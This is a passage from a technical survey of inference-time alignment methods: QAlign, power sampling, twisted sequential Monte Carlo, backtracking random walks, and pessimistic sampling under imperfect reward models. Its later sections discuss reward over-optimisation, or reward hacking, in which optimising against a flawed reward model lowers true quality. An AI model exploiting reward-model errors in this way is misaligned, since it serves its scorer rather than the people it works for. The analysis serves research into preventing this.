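| Fine-tuned, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

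QAlign has the best average, but the DPO model scores slightly higher on three of the five benchmarks. QAlign's lead over the DPO model comes from MATH500 and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Voting explains part of QAlign's large lead over best-of-N, since a plain majority vote beats best-of-N by 8.8 points without using the reward model. QAlign's 4.8-point lead over the plain vote better measures what the reward contributed.

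With the same β and unlimited samples, the weighted vote and QAlign would settle on the same answers. At 1,024 samples they were 7.9 points apart, so at least one of them was still far from its limit. Much of that gap comes from IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions. Without IFEval, the gap is about 3.3 points.

A second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a reward model trained specifically for mathematics, with β = 1 and 4,096 solutions per problem. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign for a while, but its error rate later rose while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in those problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign needed a large budget just to match a plain majority vote.

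Faria and Smith attribute the difference to best-of-N's lack of a fixed target. If rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, their approximation implies that the typical reward from best-of-1,024 is similar to that from a tilted distribution with β ≈ 0.32σ. QAlign's β stays fixed, so extra steps improve the approximation without strengthening the tilt. However, Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain would accept about half of its proposals on 128 GSM8K training examples. This keeps the chain moving, but it bases the reward's weight on the sampler's acceptance rate rather than on anyone's preferences.

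### Power sampling

MCMC can also work without a reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to π0(y)^α with α > 1. It makes probable responses more probable still. Since

π0(y)^α = π0(y) exp((α − 1) log π0(y))

the power distribution is a tilted target whose reward is the model's own log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1). Karan and Du use α = 4, so β is 1/3.

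The power distribution raises the probability of the whole response to the power α, whereas low-temperature sampling raises each next-token distribution to that power separately. Suppose a first token with probability 0.6 leads to ten equally likely completions, and another with probability 0.4 leads to only one. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks the first token 84% of the time. Under the power distribution, the second has probability 99.5%, because its single completion has probability 0.4 and each of the other ten has only 0.06. Low-temperature sampling lacks the information about completions that a twist would supply.

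Karan and Du build up the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps on all the text so far. Each step cuts the text at a random point, as in QAlign, but samples the new ending from the base model at temperature 1/4. The method therefore needs token probabilities, both to evaluate the target and to correct for the different proposal. On MATH500, it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

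They compared it with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the MATH training problems:

| Model | Benchmark | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
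| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models were not trained on. The Phi comparison is weak evidence, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. Much of power sampling's gain came from lowering the temperature, which accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

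Later results on harder problems are much less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran power sampling on three base models. On MATH500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The figure is low partly because their baseline was stronger, since their standard sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME competition problems, with up to 8,192 tokens per response, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

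Zhang and colleagues also replaced the base model's preferred token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore came from a small number of token choices, and power sampling mostly failed to reproduce their effect. The experiment doesn't show whether it failed because of the power distribution itself or because ten steps per block were too few to reach it.

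### When likely answers are right

Power sampling can only help if probable responses tend to be correct. In the four-response example, the power distribution with α = 4 gives A, the response with the lowest reward, a probability of 94%, and the average reward falls from 0.52 to 0.06.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give the exact condition. For any property f of a response, such as being correct (1) or not (0), the effect of raising α is

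d E[f]/dα = Cov(f, log π0)

with the average and the covariance both taken under the current power distribution. Accuracy on a prompt rises with α only where correct responses to that prompt tend to be more probable than incorrect ones.

The experiments covered the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 model families, six benchmarks and eight ways of generating text, two of which target the power distribution. Across the questions in a benchmark, answers with higher probability under the model were often more likely to be correct, most clearly on MATH500. But a sampler has to choose between responses to the same question, and among those the correlation was often weak or centred on zero. Generation settings that raised the probability of the text did not reliably make it more correct.

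The correlation within a question was larger when the model already answered more of its attempts correctly. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base. With eight attempts per problem on MATH500, power sampling had higher average accuracy than standard sampling but solved fewer of the 500 problems at least once (400 compared with 408). Power sampling seems to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude. Karan and Du had found a clearer benefit over repeated attempts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where power sampling solved more problems than standard sampling until the two converged at large numbers of attempts.

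### Revision in continuous spaces

QAlign and power sampling replace the whole ending of a response because a token cannot shift slightly towards another token. Networks compute with continuous quantities, however, and a method can revise those in small steps instead.

In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) revise a base-model response using Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), which follows gradients through a continuous latent space towards lower "energy". Lower energy means higher probability under the optimal policy. The aim is to reach good responses that a weak base model would rarely generate among a few candidates. They report relative improvements over the next-best method of up to 77.5% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 16.4% on MATH. These are best cases and measure task performance, not closeness to the target.

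Adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP) adds random perturbations to the network's last internal layer and fits their distribution separately for each prompt, giving more weight to perturbations that led to high rewards. This resembles variational inference on one prompt at a time. It avoids the compromise of fitting one network to all prompts, but the chosen family of perturbations limits how good the fit can be.

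### How long the chains take

QAlign and the Metropolis–Hastings form of power sampling are both guaranteed to converge to their targets as the number of steps grows, because cutting a response before its first token and regenerating it can produce any other response. Being iterative doesn't by itself give SEA or AISP the same guarantee. Gradient-based samplers generally need ever smaller steps or an accept–reject correction to be exact, and plain optimisation converges to a single good point rather than a distribution.

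The guarantee also doesn't establish how many steps are enough. Karan and Du warn that this number, the mixing time, can grow exponentially in the worst case, and they add text in blocks partly to avoid bad starting points. In their tests, accuracy rose until about ten steps per block and then levelled off. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same for a variant of the method, in which going from 10 to 12 steps changed accuracy on MATH500 by between −0.6 and +0.1 points. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), which runs several chains that exchange states, most of the gain came by the fourth step.

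A chain's accuracy can plateau before the chain has converged. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, kept Karan and Du's target and number of steps but changed where the cuts fall. Their method cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, which often marks a decision such as the choice of a proof strategy. It was more accurate than uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, for example 79.0% against 73.1% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two converged chains with the same target would have the same accuracy, so at least one of these had not converged.

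They also prove a bound for a simplified model, a tree in which a response of T tokens contains k real decisions and all complete paths are about equally likely. Their chain needs on the order of k steps. With uniform cuts, a chain needs at least on the order of T/b steps, where b is the position of the first decision, because it can change that decision only by cutting at or before it. In practice, a full run of Karan and Du's algorithm, with 160 steps over 16 blocks, proposes to revisit a decision at token 10 fewer than two times on average, and more than half of those proposals fall in the first four blocks.

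The theorem does not cover QAlign, but QAlign also chooses its cut point uniformly at random. If the first 5 tokens of a 500-token solution settle its approach, about 10 of 1,024 steps will propose a different one. Most of those proposals will probably be rejected, because the base model has to rewrite everything after the cut. For a response made of ten independent parts, each with the example's four options, typical responses under the target have a total reward about 11 higher than typical base-model responses, and QAlign accepts a drop of that size about once in 80,000 attempts. The later parts can therefore improve through small changes, but the opening hardly ever changes. Random walks over partial responses can avoid discarding so much text at once, because they can backtrack a little at a time.

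## How far off can the samples be, and how would one know?

Even when the reward measures exactly what people want, a sampler can miss the tilted target. Token-by-token methods depend on twists, and learned twists are always somewhat wrong. The resulting sampling error depends on the response's length and on whether the algorithm can undo a bad step.

### The cost of exact samples

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, compare the computation needed for exact rejection sampling with and without twists. Without twists, the sampler accepts or rejects whole responses, and the computation again depends on the largest ratio π*(y)/π0(y), which they call sequence-level coverage. With the optimal twist, the sampler can reject single tokens, and the computation per token depends on the largest such ratio for any next token, which they call action-level coverage.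 In the four-response example, sequence-level coverage is 20.8 and action-level coverage is 4.6. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a limit of 2 per token still allows a ratio of 2^H for a response of H tokens.

The main example uses an alphabet of three letters. The base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each of H positions, and the target keeps only the strings without a c, all equally likely. A base-model string of 100 letters avoids c with probability (2/3)^100, so rejecting whole strings takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ draws on average. The optimal twist is (2/3)^(H−h) for a prefix of h letters without a c, and zero for any other prefix. With this twist, the sampler rejects each c as soon as it appears, so it needs on average 1.5 draws per position, or 150 letters for the whole string.

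### How small errors in the twists add up

Now suppose the twist is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise. The token-level sampler then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. For ε = 0.1, this is 52.4%. Each twist is off by at most 10%, but the sampler repeats the bias at every position, so a string of 100 a's becomes 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely as a string of 100 b's, although the target makes them equally likely.

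The table shows the resulting error for ε = 0.1. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Length H | Total variation distance from target | KL(output‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 11.3 |

The average number of a's shifts by about εH/4. The standard deviation of the count under the target is √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. This is why Rohatgi and colleagues can prove that the total variation distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum.

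In their second example, the twist is accurate but one token late. The base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, while the target gives each position a 73% chance of a one. The late twist is within a factor of two of the correct value, but it does not depend on the newest token. It therefore cannot affect the choice of that token, and the sampler reproduces the base model. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 per token, or 12 for a response of 100 tokens.

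Each optimal twist equals the average of the optimal twists one token later, but the twists in both examples break this consistency rule. If estimated twists satisfy the rule exactly, they are the correct twists for some other reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the output error then does not grow with length. Twists that a network learns by regression need not satisfy the rule.

### A random walk that deletes tokens

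A late twist can still show that the previous token was a mistake, which is useful if the sampler can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB). It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly exact random samples of them.

VGB moves between prefixes, starting from the empty one. On each step it stays where it is with probability one half, which ensures that the walk settles down instead of alternating between odd and even lengths. Otherwise, it picks a move from the current prefix s with probability proportional to these weights:

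- Adding a token has weight π0(token | s) × ψ(s, token).
- Deleting the last token has weight ψ(s).

It can only add at the empty prefix and only delete at a complete response, where ψ is exactly the exponentiated reward, exp(r/β).

An inflated ψ(s) makes the walk enter s too often but raises the weight for deleting the last token of s by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. In the long run, moves from s to a longer prefix s′ occur at a rate proportional to π0(s′)ψ(s′), and moves back occur at the same rate. For a complete response y, this product is π0(y) exp(r(y)/β). The walk therefore visits complete responses in exactly the target's proportions, even if the twists on incomplete responses are wrong.

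Swapping the two twists in the four-response example gives ψ(u) = 12.11 and ψ(v) = 1.573. From the empty prefix, 98.6% of moves then go to u, but 89% of moves from u return to the empty prefix, compared with 11% from v. The token-level sampler would start only 1.4% of responses with v, whereas in the long run 46% of the complete responses that VGB visits start with v, which is the correct share. The bad twists do slow the walk, which spends 9.6% of its time at complete responses, compared with 25% with the correct twists.

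Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every twist is within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimal one, the walk needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. If the walk ends at a complete response, that response comes from a distribution within total variation distance δ of the target. This happens with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so one has to repeat the run on the order of H times, which takes about H³ steps in total. A variant that spends more time at complete responses reduces this to H². For a 100-token response, H² is 10,000 steps before any constants, which is far below 4 × 10¹⁷ but far above the 100 steps of ordinary generation.

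Limiting the error of every twist is a strong assumption. The paper also proves a much weaker guarantee that assumes only a limit on the average error over prefixes drawn from the target. It needs a number of steps that grows as H⁵, and it ensures only that responses drawn from the target rarely get far too little probability in the output. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, "far too little" means less than 1/58,000 of the response's target probability, and responses holding up to 10% of the target's probability may fall below that.

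### VGB in tests

To save time, the experiments stopped the walk at the first complete response it reached, a shortcut that the theorems do not cover. With the swapped twists, this would give responses starting with v a 10% share, which is better than 1.4% but well short of 46%.

On the three-letter problem with learned twists, VGB still had a lower KL divergence from the target than the token-level sampler, and its advantage grew with length. A second test used a small transformer that completes strings of balanced brackets. The transformer often made mistakes because its training data contained mostly square brackets, while the prompts contained many round ones. VGB was compared with blockwise best-of-N and blockwise rejection sampling, and no setting of either method beat it on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers.

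The tests on pretrained language models are modest. Qwen2.5-0.5B generated test cases for a Python function, and Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 correct outputs per method with the target for each of 20 random seeds. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for the token-level sampler, a gap of about two standard errors. The methods were about equal in the types of object they produced and in the number of distinct test cases.

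In another test, the same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The usual method for such constraints blocks each forbidden token as it comes up, which can lead the model into awkward sentences. VGB can back out of them, even with a simple formula in place of a learned twist. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rated VGB's text more coherent over a wide range of settings. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits require extra computation.

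### When approximate twists are good enough for SMC

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects its twists by reweighting particles, and the open question for a finite number of particles is how accurate the twists must be. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, from February 2026, answers in terms of the consistency rule. It defines the Bellman error ε so that a prefix's twist and the average twist one step later never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. It also assumes that a single step never changes the twist by more than a factor of L. With the base model as the proposal, a response of T steps comes from a distribution within total variation distance δ of the target if the number of particles is at least

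L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

If ε is 1/T, the exponential factor stays below e⁶ ≈ 403 at any length. The number of particles then grows in proportion to T, and the total computation grows as T². If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 4 × 10²⁴ for 100 steps. So this bound is polynomial only if the Bellman error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T as responses get longer.

The paper also proves that any algorithm that works by sampling from the base model and evaluating twists needs, in the worst case, computation that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For ε = 0.1, this is about 600 at 100 steps and 4 × 10²⁷ at 1,000.

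This is consistent with VGB's guarantee, which tolerates a fixed ε, because the two papers measure different errors. A Bellman error of 10% at each step can compound to a factor of 13,800 over 100 steps, whereas VGB's guarantee assumes a limit on the total error of every twist. Conversely, twists that are all within 10% of optimal can have a Bellman error of up to 21%. The number of particles given by the formula then grows exponentially. That number is sufficient, but SMC may need far fewer.

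The formula is useful for showing which property of the twists matters as responses get longer, but not for choosing how many particles to use in practice. For T = 100, ε = 0.01, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, it gives about 12 million particles, while the language-model SMC experiments described earlier used between 4 and about 100.

Under this bound, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many particles. The paper's alternative is to generate complete responses with the token-level sampler and apply a Metropolis–Hastings test to each one. Under the same condition on ε, the number of tests grows only with log(1/δ), so the same improvement takes about three times as many tests. But each test takes a lot of computation, because the method draws on the order of T² candidates at every step to make the accept–reject rule reliable.

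Common training losses do not guarantee either condition. Losses based on the recursion reduce the Bellman error, and regression on final rewards reduces the total error, but only on average over the training data. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that some natural average-case conditions, such as a small average relative error over the base model's own prefixes, are too weak for any efficient sampler to offer a useful guarantee. In the three-letter problem, fewer than two in a billion base-model strings are still free of c after 50 letters, so a twist could be badly wrong on every prefix that the target uses and still have a tiny average error.

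### Predicting reward without ranking candidates

A twist can also look accurate because of which responses it is tested on. The learned twist in *LatticeSMC* (October 2026) predicted reward well across prompts but could not rank particles for the same prompt. The paper is about music and dance rather than text, and its twist experiments used diffusion models with 4 million and 38 million parameters that generate dance to music in four five-second chunks. The reward was high when a chunk repeated the movements from two chunks earlier. It was chosen for its long-range dependence, not as a measure of dance quality.

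The explanation applies to SMC in any domain. All particles in a run answer the same prompt, so any part of the twist that depends only on the prompt multiplies all their weights equally and cancels when SMC normalises them. If some pieces of music lead to far more repetition than others, a network can predict rewards well by learning which pieces do, even if it can't distinguish between two dances to the same music.

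With 32 particles, using the learned twist was worse than using none:

| Twist on the 4-million-parameter model | Change in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | −0.053 | −0.083 to −0.028 |
| Learned from weights within each set of particles | −0.014 | −0.033 to −0.002 |
| Estimated from 16 completions per particle | +0.058 | +0.034 to +0.083 |

The baseline, SMC that resamples on the rewards of the chunks finished so far, reached 0.924. The learned twist lowered this to 0.871, below the 0.895 from weighting finished sequences. On the larger model, the drop was 0.018. SMC would still converge to the right target with any of these twists, but 32 particles are too few for the final weights to correct the errors a poor twist introduces.

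Completing each particle 16 times and averaging did improve the result (third row), so useful information about the future existed, but this took much more computation. With up to four completions per particle, spending the same computation on more particles worked better.

*LatticeSMC* therefore recommends that, before training any twist, one generate several prefixes for one prompt, complete each several times, and measure how much of the variation in reward lies between prefixes. When that share is small, even a perfect twist can help only a little. For a separate text-to-music model, with a reward for matching the prompt, the first of four chunks accounted for 47% of the variation and the first three for 66%. The experiments cannot settle whether learned twists for language models often fail in this way, but the same check can be run on text.

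### Bounding the error with the partition function

These theorems don't establish how close a particular sampler is to its target, but estimating the partition function Z can help. The evidence lower bound is below log Z by the sampler's KL divergence from the target, so subtracting it from an upper bound on log Z gives an upper bound on that divergence. Zhao and colleagues showed how to obtain both bounds from SMC.

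At each step, SMC computes a weight for each of its K particles. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z:

Ẑ = (average weight at step 1) × … × (average weight at step T)

This estimate is correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log Ẑ over many runs is at most log Z. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. The algorithm puts this sample among the K particles and keeps at least one copy of it at every resampling step, while the other particles evolve as usual. Over many such runs, the average of log Ẑ is at least log Z.

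In the four-response example, log Z is 0.966. With the base model as the proposal and no resampling, the bounds are:

| Draws K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

For K = 1, the lower bound is the base model's average reward and the upper bound is the target's. Their distances from log Z are the two KL divergences between the base model and the target, 0.446 and 0.683. For larger K, the lower bound's distance from log Z is at least KL(output‖target) and the upper bound's is at least KL(target‖output), where the output is the single response that the method returns. The difference between the bounds is therefore at least the sum of the two divergences, so one can limit that sum without knowing log Z.

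Both bounds are necessary. If a sampler never finds a rare but important group of responses, its lower bound can level off and look as if it has converged. An exact target sample will sometimes come from the missing group and raise the upper bound.

The difficulty with these bounds is getting exact samples from a distribution that is hard to sample. Sometimes the base model can generate the text first and the condition can be drawn afterwards, as in twist training for missing text. For example, if one draws a star rating for a finished review from a classifier's probabilities and gets one star, the review is an exact sample from the posterior given one star. This is quick when the outcome is common, but as slow as rejection sampling when the outcome is rare or the tilt towards high rewards is strong. The bounds are therefore most practical on problems easy enough to solve exactly offline,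 which can then serve as tests for methods meant for harder ones.

### Measured distances for PPO and twisted proposals

Once log Z is known, one can also measure how far a trained model q is from the target, provided that one can compute the probability q gives to a response:

KL(q‖π*) = E_q[log q − log π0 − r/β] + log Z

KL(π*‖q) = E_π*[log π0 + r/β − log q] − log Z

For each direction of the divergence, an error in log Z shifts the estimates for all models by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking. The error cancels when the two divergences are added.

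Zhao and colleagues used these formulas in 2024 on three tasks with small models:

- **Toxic stories:** TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters, wrote 20 tokens. The target weighted each story by a classifier's probability that it was toxic.
- **One-star reviews:** GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for 10 tokens. The target weighted each text by the probability of a one-star rating.
- **Infilling:** TinyStories wrote 15 tokens to fit the 10 tokens that came next, and the results are averages over 2,000 different endings.

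They estimated log Z with 500 particles and averaged over 2,000 samples from each distribution. Each cell gives the reverse KL, KL(q‖π*), followed by the forward KL, KL(π*‖q). The figures for twisted proposals are for single draws without resampling, so full SMC with the same twists could come closer to π*. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a model to minimise forward KL, as Khalifa and colleagues did. PPO minimises reverse KL, as in RLHF.

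| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted proposal, contrastive learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twisted proposal, FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest reverse KL but a higher forward KL than DPG or the contrastive method. One would expect this pattern if PPO concentrated on part of the target and neglected the rest, which the literature calls mode-dropping. But the difference in forward KL is small. PPO's forward KL of 1.32 means it gives a typical target response about 27% of its correct probability, compared with 34% for the contrastive method, whose forward KL is 1.07.

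The gap is much larger on infilling, where PPO's forward KL is nearly three times DPG's. But DPG trained on exact target samples there, whereas PPO learned only from its own outputs. On reviews, PPO has a higher KL than the contrastive method and DPG in both directions, and its results varied widely between runs, which looks more like incomplete training than mode-dropping. FUDGE also has a high forward KL on two of the tasks, even though it doesn't minimise reverse KL.

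The divergences are therefore consistent with PPO dropping modes but do not show it directly. Zhao and colleagues did not check which kinds of response were missing, and a model can also have a high forward KL because it gives slightly too little probability to many responses. They matched the methods by number of samples and did not tune how many updates PPO made on each batch. The responses were only 10 to 20 tokens long, so the experiments cannot show how the gaps would change over the thousands of tokens that current models write, where the theory predicts that inaccurate twists cause the most trouble.

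## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

A reward model gives high scores to good responses and to some bad ones. A sampler that follows the scores more closely produces more of both.

Suppose response D in the four-response example, which the reward model scores at 4, has a true reward of −4, perhaps because it is a confident answer that cites an invented source. The scores for A, B and C (0, 1 and 2) are correct, so the reward model is wrong about only 1% of the base model's responses.

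| Method | Probability of D | Average modelled reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.010 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.039 | 1.29 | 0.98 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.077 | 1.71 | 1.09 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.634 | 3.27 | −1.80 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exact sampling, β = 2 | 0.052 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Exact sampling, β = 1 | 0.208 | 1.65 | −0.01 |

At β = 1, exact samples from the target have a lower average true reward than responses from the base model. Soft best-of-N has an average true reward of 0.65 with four draws, but this falls towards −0.01 as more draws bring its samples closer to the same target. The average true reward of best-of-N peaks at N = 8, drops below the base model's at N = 29 and tends to −4 as N increases.

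The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 (β ≈ 1.10) has a higher modelled reward, but its average true reward is 0.15, compared with 0.98 for best-of-4. Best-of-4 does better because it is unaffected by how far D's score exceeds C's, and the reward model gets that difference wrong.

A more accurate sampler therefore makes the outcome depend more on the target, so safety depends on the reward model and β. QAlign keeps β fixed, so extra computation doesn't strengthen the tilt. But choosing β well cannot fully repair a bad target. In the example, the best β is about 2.8 and gives an average true reward of only 0.50.

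### The rise and fall of the true reward

Raising the modelled reward while the true reward falls is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised responses against the smaller models. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the responses moved away from the base model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

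- Best-of-N: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at d = a/b. By the usual formula for its KL divergence, best-of-N reaches only d ≈ 2.4 with 1,000 draws, so keeping N modest can limit over-optimisation. These experiments measure disagreement between two reward models, and human judgements might differ from both.

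In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for best-of-N and some other methods, the average true reward follows one of four patterns as optimization against the reward model increases. It rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but the first of these patterns is steady improvement.

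The theorem is also too broad, because it places almost no restriction on how the true reward relates to the modelled one. Suppose responses are ranked by modelled reward, and the lowest 90% have a true reward of 0, the next 9.9% have 1, the next 0.099% have 0 and the top 0.001% have 1. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.10 at N = 1, 0.95 at N = 50, 0.10 at N = 10,000 and 1.00 at N = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the modelled reward increases, as in the four-response example.

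### How much a reward error can cost

Huang and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of that of a comparator, a good model one would like to match. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on responses from the base model:

ε² = E_π0[(modelled reward − true reward)²]

In the example, D contributes an error of 8 with probability 0.01, so ε² = 0.64 and ε = 0.8. This looks modest because the base model rarely produces D. For any other model π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

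|average modelled reward − average true reward| ≤ √(C(π) ε²)

where C(π) = E_π[π/π0] is the coverage measure used for importance sampling, now applied to π. For a model that always answers D, C is 100 and the limit is √64 = 8, which is exactly the error. For the target at β = 1, C is 5.4, the limit is 1.86 and the actual gap is 1.66. A model that concentrates on responses the base model rarely gives can therefore turn a small average error into a large one.

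Huang and colleagues prove that some of this cost is unavoidable in the worst case. For any method and any achievable coverage C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

¼ √(C ε²)

and the comparator's coverage is no more than C. If rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. Extra computation cannot reduce it, because the method has no other information about the true reward. The result doesn't imply that every problem is this hard. The errors of a real reward model may fall mostly on responses that no good method would favour.

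For best-of-N, there is a further problem. It can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so its coverage figure is at most N and the reward error can cost up to √(N ε²). With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the upper bound on its regret is

C log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²)

As N grows, the first term falls because the batch is more likely to contain a good response, and the second rises because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. At the best N, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the unavoidable shortfall is proportional to ε. When ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times larger than ε. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which no choice of N lets best-of-N improve on the ε^(2/3) rate.

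Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee when the comparator never makes any response much more likely than the base model does. With a suitable N, best-of-N's regret is then proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. But one still has to find that N, and it may differ from prompt to prompt.

### A stronger penalty on rare responses

KL divergence penalises large increases in probability only mildly. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence but 100 to C. Since the possible reward error grows with C, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which they define as (C − 1)/2. The model that maximises the average modelled reward minus β times this divergence is

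π(y) = π0(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight on a response grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In the example, β = 0.5 gives λ = 0.05 and probabilities of 0, 0.570, 0.351 and 0.079. The average true reward is 0.96, close to the best that any β achieves with this penalty and nearly twice the best for the exponential tilt. (The values of β for the two penalties aren't comparable, so only the best results are.)

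Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from this distribution approximately:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which their average weight is 1.
3. Go through a set of N responses and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (R_max − λ)/β, where R_max is the highest possible reward. Return the first one accepted.
4. If the algorithm accepts none, return another draw from the base model.

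The experiments reuse the same N responses in steps 1 and 3, and fall back on best-of-N in step 4.

Rejection sampling also needs far fewer draws with the linear weights. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, no response becomes more than 21 times as likely as under the base model, whereas with an exponential tilt the ratio can be as high as exp(20), or about 500 million. The number of draws needed with the linear weights is therefore roughly R_max/β, apart from a logarithmic factor.

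With β = ε/√C, the regret is at most a constant times √(C ε²), which matches the unavoidable regret. Developers don't know ε or C, so in practice they have to tune β. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes. The true reward may still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

### Results for pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and the university-level mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and drew their samples from these. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for their method at its best β and for best-of-8,192, with two reward models, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and ARMO-RM (8 billion).

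| Base model and benchmark | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Llama 3 3B, GSM8K | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.4 | +3.3 | +26.7 | +21.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

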